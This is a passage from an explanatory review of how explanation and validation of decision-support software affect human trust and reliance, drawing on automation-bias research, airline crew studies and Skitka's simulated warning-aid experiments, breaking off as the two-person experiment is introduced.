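# How explanation and validation of AI decision support affect trust and reliance in high-stakes teams

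## Trust, reliance, explanation and validation

Decision support is software that gives recommendations or warnings but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use it to read scans and flag patients who may be getting worse, airlines use it to warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and armed forces use it to identify and propose targets. The people it advises mostly work in teams with ranks, and they have learned through practice whose word to trust. Often the software doesn't show the reasons for its advice, and often no one has tested it where it will be used before it is introduced. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have studied when people in these conditions follow the advice, when they ignore it, and who notices if it is wrong.

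In a hypothetical case, a junior doctor looks at the head scan of a man who has fallen and suspects a small bleed, but the department's software has marked the scan as clear. The senior doctor glances at the software's result and proposes to send the man home. If the software is wrong, whether anyone notices depends on what the two doctors know about how it reached its result, what evidence there is that it works with this hospital's scanner and patients, what they have learned on earlier shifts about the software and each other, and who in the room could still catch an error. The junior doctor could, but would have to overcome the authority gradient, the difference in rank or status that makes it hard for a junior to challenge a senior.

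### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, saying that the senior doctor "trusts" the software can conflate trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a person or system when a mistake would have serious consequences. Trustworthiness is how far the person or system deserves that trust. Reliance is acting on the advice, which an observer can see and count. The doctor may trust software that does not deserve it, or may doubt the software and follow its advice anyway because the waiting room is full.

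Much later work builds on the definition of trust in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper, which is about employees and managers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is a willingness to take a risk, which a person can have without actually taking one.

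Cooperation and predictability can both be mistaken for trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. A superior who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so subordinates keep bad news to themselves. When the junior doctor goes along with the senior, an onlooker sees agreement, but she may be doing so because she can predict how the senior would react to being contradicted.

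In Mayer and colleagues' account, a person's trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so a colleague may deserve trust with a scan but not with a distressed family. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor with great skill and a spotless record may still feel no attachment to an employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to him, while a kind mentor without skill can seriously damage a career. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, and this inclination matters most before they know much about the other party.

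### What carries over to machines

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied this account to machines and gave each of the three grounds a counterpart. The counterpart of ability is performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. The match is close, since software, like a colleague, can be good at one task and poor at another, and a record of results is evidence about both. The counterpart of integrity is process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. This match is looser because a program holds no principles, though a user can still judge whether a competent person would accept its way of reaching an answer. The counterpart of benevolence is purpose, meaning what the designers built the system for and whether the present use fits that. This match barely holds, because the intentions belong to the designers and not to the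 automation.

Trust between people is also mutual, which trust in a machine cannot be. A junior who knows that her senior depends on her may take more care as a result, but software works the same whether or not anyone relies on it. Lee and See describe an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants handed over to the supposed colleague more readily when they thought that others would rate them as untrustworthy. This concern did not affect handovers to the machine, which depended more closely on how much participants trusted it. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of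 it when the partner is a machine.

Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust between people. Between people, it usually starts from observed performance and becomes something like faith only after long acquaintance. In another experiment that Lee and See report, operators who had read a written description of a machine's purpose started from faith and judged its reliability later. A ward that first learns about its software from a vendor's briefing is in a similar position.

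Trust only partly determines reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs and leads to an intention to rely on the machine, and then to the act itself. Workload, people's confidence in their own skill, and whether they have time to switch the machine on also affect whether they rely on it.

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and how often it is right. Trust can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated case by case. Suppose the scan software is right nine times in ten, and the senior doctor trusts it accordingly. That trust is well calibrated overall. But if the software is nearly perfect on large bleeds and barely better than chance on small ones, and the doctor trusts it equally on both, the trust is poorly calibrated case by case. Lee and See use two terms for this finer match. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes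 levels of capability, and specificity is whether trust follows particular functions and moments.

### Four outcomes of advice, and one error outside them

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows or rejects it.

| | The user follows it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance; algorithm aversion belongs here |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance; automation bias and commission errors belong here | Correct rejection |

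Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking, as when a senior doctor reads the software's result instead of the scan. It can lead to a commission error, which means following wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. People also follow wrong advice when no available information contradicts it, but that is not a commission error. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a related distinction between reliance graded by outcome, where following advice counts as a fault whenever the advice proves wrong, and reliance graded by strategy, where deferring is appropriate if the user could expect the system to do better than they would. An inquiry that starts from the outcome will tend to miss that a doctor may have deferred sensibly even though the advice was wrong.

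How often people check AI advice depends on how much time and effort it takes to check it independently. Checking advice about a head scan may take a few minutes of careful looking, but a forecast that a patient will deteriorate by morning may be impossible to check conclusively until then. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on following and rejecting AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report that people weigh this effort against the value of a correct answer, and over-rely less when that value is high.

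Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. It can vary with the task. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, describe experiments in which participants were reluctant to use an algorithm for predicting students' grades, yet trusted one too much for classifying software repositories. They suggest that participants may have lacked the knowledge for the second task. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, also apply the term to cases where the user rightly rejects wrong advice, so it covers both good judgement and harmful stubbornness.

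The table has no cell for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Its rows only cover advice that somebody received. Lee and See use the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of people trusting automation too much. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This accident does not fit the table because the crew had no bad recommendation to reject.

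Small differences in design determine which kind of error a team is exposed to. The software in the emergency department marked the scan "clear", so following it would be a commission error if the bleed is visible on the scan. If the software had only flagged suspicious scans and left this one unmarked, missing the same bleed would be an omission error. Alarcon and Capiola use "compliance" for acting when the machine gives a cue and "reliance" for holding back when it gives none, though most of the literature uses "reliance" for both. A hospital that reviews only its alerts will find false alarms and ignored warnings, but to find omission errors it must also review the patients for whom no alert sounded.

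### Why telling right from wrong advice matters more than trusting

A little arithmetic shows how the four outcomes add up. Let the system be right in a share *a* of cases, and let the user accept right advice at rate *p* and wrong advice at rate *q*. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The user can therefore end up correct by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, and the share of correct decisions is

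*a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q)*

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) also equates appropriate reliance with the accuracy of the user's decisions. It defines appropriate reliance as matching the system's correct predictions and departing from its incorrect ones.

In an example with 1,000 scans, the software is right on 900 (*a* = 0.90). One doctor accepts 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. She is correct on 855 scans by accepting right advice and on 30 by rejecting wrong advice, or 88.5% in total. The software alone would have scored 90%, so her review lowered accuracy. A second doctor also accepts 95% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. He is correct on 855 plus 70 scans, or 92.5%.

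Ranking the two doctors by how often they agree with the software would put them in the wrong order. The first accepts its output on 925 scans and the second on 885, so the first appears to trust it more, but makes 40 more mistakes.

A user improves on the system only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones, that is, when *(1 − a)(1 − q)* exceeds *a(1 − p)*. Both doctors reject 45 right answers, so each has to catch more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones to improve on the system. As the software gets more accurate, a doctor who rejects the same share of its right answers has to catch a larger share of its errors. If it were right on 990 scans of 1,000, a doctor who still rejected 5% of its right answers would lose about 50 of them and could correct at most 10 errors.

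Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate. If the system is right more than half the time, such a person does better by accepting more of its advice, but can at most match the system's accuracy, by accepting all of it. Doing better than the system requires telling right advice from wrong. The overall rate of reliance therefore does not determine final accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right in 66.7% of cases and users follow it in 66.7% of cases, final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject.

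Real participants can often distinguish right advice from wrong, but only partly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The researchers set the advice to be wrong on four of the 15 students, so it was right 73% of the time. Participants followed it 73% of the time, and 73% of their final decisions were right. Under the formula, these figures imply that they accepted roughly 82% of the right advice and about half of the wrong advice. They could therefore tell the two apart to some degree, but they lost as much accuracy by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

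A display can also raise *p* and *q* together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. Showing participants that the two assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, even though the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing participants a disagreement did not change their decisions.

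### Explanation and validation

If discrimination is what counts, the doctors need information that helps them tell correct results from incorrect ones. An explanation is information about why the system produced a particular output. Validation is testing how often the system is right on cases that were not used to build it. In Lee and See's terms, an explanation concerns process and validation concerns performance, and neither can replace the other. The doctors could know exactly which part of a scan led to the result "clear" without knowing how often such results are correct, or know the precise error rate without knowing why this scan produced that result.

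Users want explanations because AI systems are often opaque, meaning that users cannot see why a system gave its output. Deep neural networks, which are used for most current image reading, pass the input through a great many weighted nodes. Alarcon and Capiola point out that a person could not make sense of all these nodes even if every number were visible. Developers therefore add a simplified explanation.

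Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the result. Alarcon and Capiola show a photograph that a program has classified as a civilian airplane, with the influential areas tinted green. Most of these areas are on the aircraft, but some are on the background, which a viewer may find informative. A list of the same weights by pixel would be accurate but useless. Similar cases are past examples with a known answer, such as earlier scans that resemble this one, shown with the patients' eventual diagnoses. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, for example that the scan would have been classified as clear without this bright spot. Written reasons explain the basis for the result in ordinary sentences.

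All of these explanations can accompany a wrong output as easily as a right one. In the student experiment, the explanation software picked the three facts about each student that best fitted the prediction, so wrong predictions also came with three supporting facts. Raees and Papangelis note that a correct prediction can also come with an incorrect explanation. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, and the results are mixed.

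Validation comes in stages, with the later ones closer to clinical use. Developers usually begin by testing the system on held-out data, which are cases they set aside before building it. If those cases come from the same hospitals and scanners as the rest, the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform elsewhere. Testing at other sites shows whether performance holds up with different patients and equipment. A silent local trial runs the software on live cases where staff will use it but hides the output from them, so investigators can compare the output with what happened without affecting any patient's treatment. Monitoring after launch checks whether performance declines when the scanner, the patients or the software itself changes. Its results are harder to interpret because staff now act on the output and so alter the outcomes it predicted. Local validation tests the system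 on the people, equipment and conditions where it will be used. Of these stages, only the silent trial and the monitoring are local by design.

A single accuracy figure can hide missed diagnoses. If two scans in 100 show a bleed, a program that marks every scan as clear is right 98% of the time but misses every bleed. Useful validation reports separately how many real bleeds the software catches and how many of its alarms are false, if possible for each type of case. The two doctors still cannot tell from these figures whether this particular scan is clear. But if they knew that the software misses a third of small bleeds on their own scanner, the junior's suspicion of a small bleed would carry more weight, whatever her rank.

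Validation also gives people a reason to trust software, as training and licensing give them a reason to trust professionals. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. A new doctor starts work with similar credentials, but the equivalent for software is test results, which exist only if someone has done the tests.

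### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires in which people rate statements about a system's reliability or competence. They measure reliance by observing what people do. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the advice, so the researcher has to record the user's first answer before showing the system's. For numerical judgements, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far their first estimate was from it. A doctor who puts a risk at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

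Agreement is the easiest of these measures to collect but also the easiest to misread, because it does not separate people who rely on the advice from people who had reached the same answer themselves (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a decision made without the software's influence as the baseline, and counts reliance only when exactly one of the two, that first decision or the advice, is correct. The switch rate separates the two groups better than agreement does, but Campagner and colleagues object that it treats a change for the worse the same as a change for the better.

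The usual fix is to measure two rates. The first is how often users switch to the system's answer when they were initially wrong and the system was right. The second is how often users keep their answer when they were initially right and the system was wrong. These correspond to *p* and *1 − q*, restricted to the cases in which advice could change a correct decision into a wrong one or the reverse. In four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions, Campagner and colleagues found agreement with the software as high as 81%, but the software's effect on decision quality varied a good deal between settings.

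Questionnaires alone are also misleading because stated trust predicts behaviour poorly. Spillner and colleagues found that questionnaire scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with each of agreement rate and switch rate. Squaring that correlation shows that stated trust accounts for about 6% of the variation between people in how far they followed the advice. Participants who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the software but relied on it just as much as the others. If a hospital's staff survey showed a lot of scepticism, these data would not support the conclusion that nobody would follow the software blindly.

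Behavioural measures also have a limitation, because asking participants for a first answer may change the behaviour under study. In the same experiment, participants who had to answer before seeing the advice followed wrong advice more often than those who saw it immediately, although an earlier study had found the opposite. Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or online crowd workers, who have neither a clinician's knowledge nor a superior in the room. On a ward, a junior doctor's final decision might match the software's advice because she found the advice persuasive or because a senior doctor overruled her, and a log of final decisions would not distinguish the two.

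## Airline crews: how practice builds trust between captain and first officer

An airliner has two qualified pilots. The captain is legally responsible for the flight and makes the final decisions, and the first officer, or co-pilot, ranks below the captain. On each flight, one pilot flies the aircraft while the other monitors, which means watching the instruments, reading checklists aloud and pointing out the flying pilot's mistakes. They usually swap these duties from one flight to the next, so on about half of all flights the first officer has to be willing to correct the captain. These crews also use automated aids, but studies of trust between pilots mostly concern how the pilots handle each other's mistakes.

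### Errors that nobody challenged

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had investigated in depth and in which it had cited the crew's actions. Its staff identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the Board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident. First officers made 54 of the 70 failures, partly because the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. In one accident, the captain did not work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft, and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

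These accidents show how monitoring fails but not how often, because mistakes that a colleague catches rarely end in an accident and so are mostly missing from the sample. The investigators also could not tell whether a silent first officer had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter from the NTSB to the US aviation regulator, points out that errors of attention or reasoning rarely leave a trace in the wreckage.

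### New crews and familiar crews

In accidents where records showed how long the captain and first officer had flown together, 11 of 15 (73%) happened on their first day as a pair and 7 of 16 (44%) on their first flight. These shares alone do not show that new crews are less safe. If crews were on their first day together in 73% of all flying days, 73% of accidents would happen on those days even if familiarity made no difference.

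The NTSB therefore asked four airlines how long their pairings lasted on average during one month of 1993. If a pairing lasts ten flights, one flight in ten is a first flight. By this method, first flights made up between 2.8% and 10.5% of all flights at the four airlines. At the two airlines that could also supply figures for days, first days made up 6.8% and 30.3% of all days.

These estimates allow a rough comparison of accident rates. Let *s* be the share of accidents that happen on first flights, and *b* the share of all flights that are first flights. The accident rate on first flights, relative to the rate on later ones, is then

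*[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]*

With *s* at 7/16 and *b* at 10.5%, the highest of the four estimates, the accident rate on first flights is about 6.6 times the rate on later flights. The same calculation for first days, again with the highest estimate, gives about 6.3. Both ratios are based on very few accidents. Seven out of 16 is compatible with a true share as low as 20%, which would reduce the first ratio to about two. The estimates of *b* are also from 1993, not the years of the accidents. Inexperience may explain part of the difference, since more than half of the first officers in the 37 accidents were in their first year in that job.

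A NASA simulator experiment gives more direct evidence, although it was designed to study fatigue. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) had 20 volunteer airline crews fly a realistic simulated trip with an unexpected mechanical fault that sharply raised the workload. Half the crews flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul flying, and the other half after at least three days off. The crews coming off duty were more tired, but they communicated more and an expert observer rated their performance as generally better. The NTSB attributes the advantage to familiarity, reporting that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than those who had not.

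Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the crews coming off duty had also just had three days of flying practice, which the rested crews lacked. The effects of familiarity and practice are hard to separate with 20 crews.

A later experiment suggests that more time together is not always better. In *Crew resource management*, Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996) compared two types of crew on the US Air Force's KC-135 tanker aircraft. Nine fixed crews had trained and flown together with no set end date, while eight formed crews were together only for a short time before their members moved to other crews. All flew the same simulated mission with an in-flight emergency. The fixed crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission, compared with 2.6 for the formed crews, but observers found no difference in major errors or teamwork. The researchers suggest that performance may decline when crew members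 become too familiar with each other.

The two experiments are compatible because they compare different amounts of familiarity. The NASA study compared a few days together with none, whereas Barker and colleagues compared an indefinite pairing with a short one. A few days of recent flying together may help a crew in an emergency, but a permanent pairing has shown no further benefit and may allow more small lapses. The studies do not establish how performance changes over weeks or months, because their crews, aircraft and measures differed. This evidence gives airlines some reason to keep two pilots together for a trip, but not for years.

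### How the trust develops

When a first officer joins a captain she has never met, she has no record of how he flies, but she may assume from his rank that he is more skilled than she is. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) found that inexperienced pilots expected a captain to be more skilled than a first officer even when the descriptions of the two were identical. This assumption may lead her to discount her own judgement when they disagree.

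On their first flights together, the first officer sees whether the captain slows down in good time and whether he keeps to the rules when he is running late. This gives her evidence about his ability and integrity, two of the three grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues describe. Meanwhile, he learns how accurate her callouts are and how soon she makes them.

By the second day of flying together, the first officer knows roughly when the captain will start the descent and ask for the flaps, so a departure from that pattern catches her attention. Familiarity thus gives her more grounds for trusting him and makes her better at noticing when something is wrong.

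When a captain or first officer makes a mistake, both usually find out quickly. If one pilot warns the other that he is about to climb through their assigned altitude, the altimeter will show within seconds whether the warning was right. Both pilots learn from this feedback whose warnings to take seriously and on what subjects, so their trust becomes better calibrated in individual cases as well as overall.

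When the first officer warns the captain to level off, his response matters as much as the accuracy of her warning. If he levels off and thanks her, she learns that it is safe to correct him, which she couldn't have learned by watching him fly. If he snaps at her, she may keep quiet next time.

Foushee (1984), in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, gives examples of this last step from confidential pilot reports. One co-pilot repeatedly told a captain about a speed limit from air traffic control, and the captain replied that he would do what he wanted. Foushee argues that co-pilots who meet such captains learn not to speak up, and then stay quiet even with captains who would welcome a correction. Another co-pilot watched his captain climb through an assigned altitude of 21,000 feet, and first mentioned it too quietly for the captain to hear. The co-pilot described the captain as very approachable,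 and blamed a bad habit, common among co-pilots, of double-checking everything before saying anything. Pilots choose what to report, so these cases illustrate how silence arises but don't show how common it is.

In an older simulator study that Foushee describes, captains at a major airline pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach in bad weather. In about a quarter of the simulated flights, the first officer did not take control and the aircraft hit the ground.

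Accident recordings also support the link between a captain's response and later silence. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Where crew members responded poorly to concerns, concerns made up a smaller part of the conversation. The effect was small and explained about 4% of the variation between accidents. No study has followed a pair of pilots from observation through to accepted challenge, so this account combines findings about separate steps.

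This trust is useful only if both pilots keep checking. A first officer who can predict her captain well may start relying on those predictions instead of looking at the instruments. This may be one reason for the fixed tanker crews' minor errors, although Barker and colleagues did not test it.

### Trust between strangers

Airlines regularly put strangers in a cockpit together and need them to work as a crew within the hour. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) used the term "swift trust" for the trust that develops in groups who meet for a limited task and then disband. The members have no time to get to know each other, so they start with trust based on each other's roles and on the institutions that put them there, and revise it as they work.

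In a cockpit, swift trust has fairly solid foundations. Each pilot knows that the other has passed regular tests. At the time of the NTSB's study, captains took a proficiency check every six months and first officers took one every year. Both pilots also follow the same procedures, including standard callouts at set points and checklists in which one reads an item and the other responds, so each can predict what the other should do next even if they have never flown together. In the briefing, the captain explains how he plans to fly and when he would abandon the landing, so the first officer knows his reasons in advance and can hold him to the plan. In a good briefing, he also asks for corrections, so she does not have to find out by trial whether he will accept them.

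Shared procedures make some errors much easier to challenge than others. The crews in the 37 accidents made 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, and 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing a landing approach that they should have abandoned. Investigators recorded a failure to challenge for 11 of the procedural errors (15%) and 28 of the tactical ones (55%). These are minimum figures because the evidence was sometimes too thin to tell. The NTSB suggests that tactical errors were harder to challenge because questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas whether a switch is on is a matter of fact. Most of the unchallenged tactical errors were also failures to act. When a captain fails to abandon a bad approach, there is no clear moment to object, and the first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to abandon it.

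Airlines have tried to turn some of these judgements into procedures. At fixed heights on the approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, the aircraft's speed and rate of descent must be within set limits, or the pilots must abandon the landing. A first officer can then report a number instead of disputing a decision. But the pilots still have to follow the rule, and in two of the accidents the captain continued past more than one of these heights outside the limits.

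### Training crews to speak up and to listen

In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Investigators found that one of the captains had suppressed his crew's critical concerns, according to *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024). By then, NASA researchers were tracing several other jet accidents to failures of leadership and coordination, and in the early 1980s airlines began to teach what became known as crew resource management (CRM). The early courses aimed to make co-pilots more assertive and captains less authoritarian. Later courses added decision-making, workload management and monitoring. The training became mandatory for pilots worldwide in 1995.

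The US aviation regulator's 1993 guidance describes training in crew teamwork in three parts. Pilots are introduced to the ideas in a classroom. They then practise them as a full crew in simulated flights and watch themselves on video. Instructors and managers repeat the same message in everyday work. The regulator warned that the improvement in attitudes tends to disappear without repeated practice.

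There is good evidence that the training changes attitudes. In *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) gave pilots the same questionnaire before and after their first course and found significant shifts towards its ideas on communication, command and the effects of stress. Across the three groups of questions, between 3% and 15% of the airline pilots and between 11% and 17% of the military aircrew moved the other way. They also rated the course as less useful, and Helmreich and colleagues worry that they may be the ones whose teamwork most needed improving.

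The link from attitudes to behaviour is less certain. In an earlier test, questionnaire answers correctly classified more than 90% of the crew members whom trained observers had independently rated as effective or ineffective. This shows that good cockpit managers hold different views from bad ones, but not that adopting those views on a course makes someone a good cockpit manager.

The evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training reduces accidents is weak, mainly because accidents are rare. A single crash can change an airline's accident rate, so a fall in the rate after a course may be chance, and Helmreich and colleagues reject claims based on such falls. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from around three per million flights in the 1960s to below one by 1990 and below 0.5 since 2000, but aircraft, instruments and air traffic control also changed over those decades. No airline has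 kept an untrained group for comparison since the training became compulsory.

### Rank in more recent accidents

If training had removed the effect of rank, accidents should be about equally common whichever pilot is flying. Becker and Ayton tested this on accidents and serious incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. They could work out who was flying in 841 of 2,293 events, and the captain was flying in 597 of those (71%). Among accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair, the captain was flying in 80%. To check whether captains simply fly more often, they looked at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is at the controls, and found that the captain was flying in 14 of them.

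They offer two explanations for the imbalance. A co-pilot may monitor a captain less effectively than a captain monitors a co-pilot, and a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. A simulator study they cite fits the first. In it, 62 airline pilots faced a landing that company rules required them to abandon. Rank made no significant difference among the pilots who were flying, but among those monitoring, captains abandoned the landing more often than co-pilots did.

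However, captains may also choose to fly the most difficult landings themselves. The bird-strike data cannot rule this out, because they show only that the two pilots fly equally often on average. To deal with the same problem, the NTSB excluded every accident in which weather, taxiing or a change of control might have made the captain more likely to be flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15, which suggests that difficult conditions do not explain the whole imbalance.

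The captain's share of events also rose between 2000 and 2020. This shows that the imbalance has outlasted CRM training, but it does not quite support Becker and Ayton's conclusion that CRM has failed to prevent poor teamwork. If training prevented half of all accidents regardless of who was flying, the number of accidents would halve but the captain's share would stay the same.

Noort and colleagues studied recordings from 172 accidents and found that somebody voiced a safety concern in all but two, which is at odds with the image of the silent first officer. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding that 31 of 37 accidents involved a failure to monitor or challenge, because Noort and colleagues counted any concern raised at any point, while the NTSB counted particular errors that went unchallenged. A crew can discuss their concerns about the weather, for example, and still say nothing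 about a fatal error in the descent.

Crew members often voiced concerns that had no effect. On one cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice that the airspeed was too low while the others were looking for a light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled. Noort and colleagues found that crews listened to juniors less than to seniors, and that poor listening was associated with greater damage to the aircraft. After about 1981, when crew resource management (CRM) began, crews listened better but also voiced fewer concerns. The researchers suggest that people who get an answer do not need to repeat themselves. They found these changes only at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of inequalities of power. All the recordings come from accidents, so the data exclude flights on which crews heeded a warning in time to prevent one.

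*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) looked more closely at how crew members responded to concerns, using 45 transcripts that included near misses as well as crashes. Useful responses either acted on the concern or tried to make sense of it. Unhelpful ones dismissed it or gave it only token attention, which a first officer may mistake for agreement. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a larger analysis of 412 incidents, found that listening helped crews recover an accurate picture of their situation, and that incidents were less severe when they recovered it. Training therefore needs to cover how captains respond to concerns as well as how junior crew members raise them.

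### Teams outside aviation

Trust is also linked to performance in teams other than airline crews, which are unusual for their standard procedures and constant testing. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams of many kinds and found that teams whose members trusted each other more tended to perform better. The correlation was 0.30, so trust accounts for about 9% of the differences in performance between teams. The link remained after allowing for trust in the leader and past performance, which makes it less likely that teams trust each other simply because they have been successful.

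The strength of the link between trust and team performance depended on how much members needed each other's work, how much their skills differed and how unevenly authority was spread. According to ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for managers, the link was strongest where a few people made the decisions, as in a cockpit. It was no stronger in temporary teams than in lasting ones. The studies measured trust and performance without changing either, so they cannot show that raising trust would improve results. They also provide little evidence about calibration, because an average level of trust does not show whether members trust the right people about the right things.

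Hospitals have also adopted CRM training. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their operating theatre staff with 34 that had not yet started. The training covered CRM methods, including briefings before operations and challenging each other over safety. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. This comes closer to testing results than anything in aviation, because deaths after surgery are common enough to count. But the hospitals were not assigned at random, and the trained ones started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15. Both groups finished at 14, so some of the larger fall may reflect an unusually high starting rate returning to normal. The study also did not measure trust,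 so it cannot show whether the training changed it.

Trust between ranks is part of the US Army's official doctrine of mission command, under which a commander states the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it as events unfold. The Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists mutual trust among seven principles, along with competence and shared understanding, and says that it grows over time from shared experience. This matches the account of how pilots come to trust each other, but the manual describes what the Army wants from its officers and is not evidence that they achieve it. Unlike in a cockpit, it is also mainly the senior officer who depends on the junior one's decisions. A first officer sits beside the captain and can correct him within seconds, but a commander may be miles away from the lieutenant who is making the decision, and so must judge the lieutenant's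 competence beforehand, in training.

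## Cockpit warning aids: why a second crew member did not catch their errors

Airliners carry automatic warning systems, which sometimes miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A second pilot ought to help then, because two people can look at the instruments and only one has to notice the error. *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes experiments that tested this. Skitka worked on them with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center.

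### An aid that was usually right

In the first experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They gave most of their attention to using a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

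Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and recommended the wrong response to the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid seems to have made people look at them less. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none. Checking the aid took only a glance at another part of the screen.

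Even so, students did better overall with the aid than without it.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The totals imply the figure of 6.0. For the six events that the aid missed, Skitka counted any response as correct, because responding showed that the student had noticed something.

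The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If these rates stayed the same, an aid that failed on one event in five, instead of about one in eight, would bring no net benefit. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real aircraft one missed engine fire could outweigh many correct responses to routine events.

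The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, almost exactly what the students scored with its help. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but made about five mistakes on events it had handled correctly, so their checking added almost nothing to its accuracy.

Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, because students underestimated it. On average, they estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when both figures were 94%. They still followed the aid most of the times their gauges contradicted it.

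### Two people instead of one

Skitka then gave a shorter version of the task to 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared the duty of watching for events and also worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

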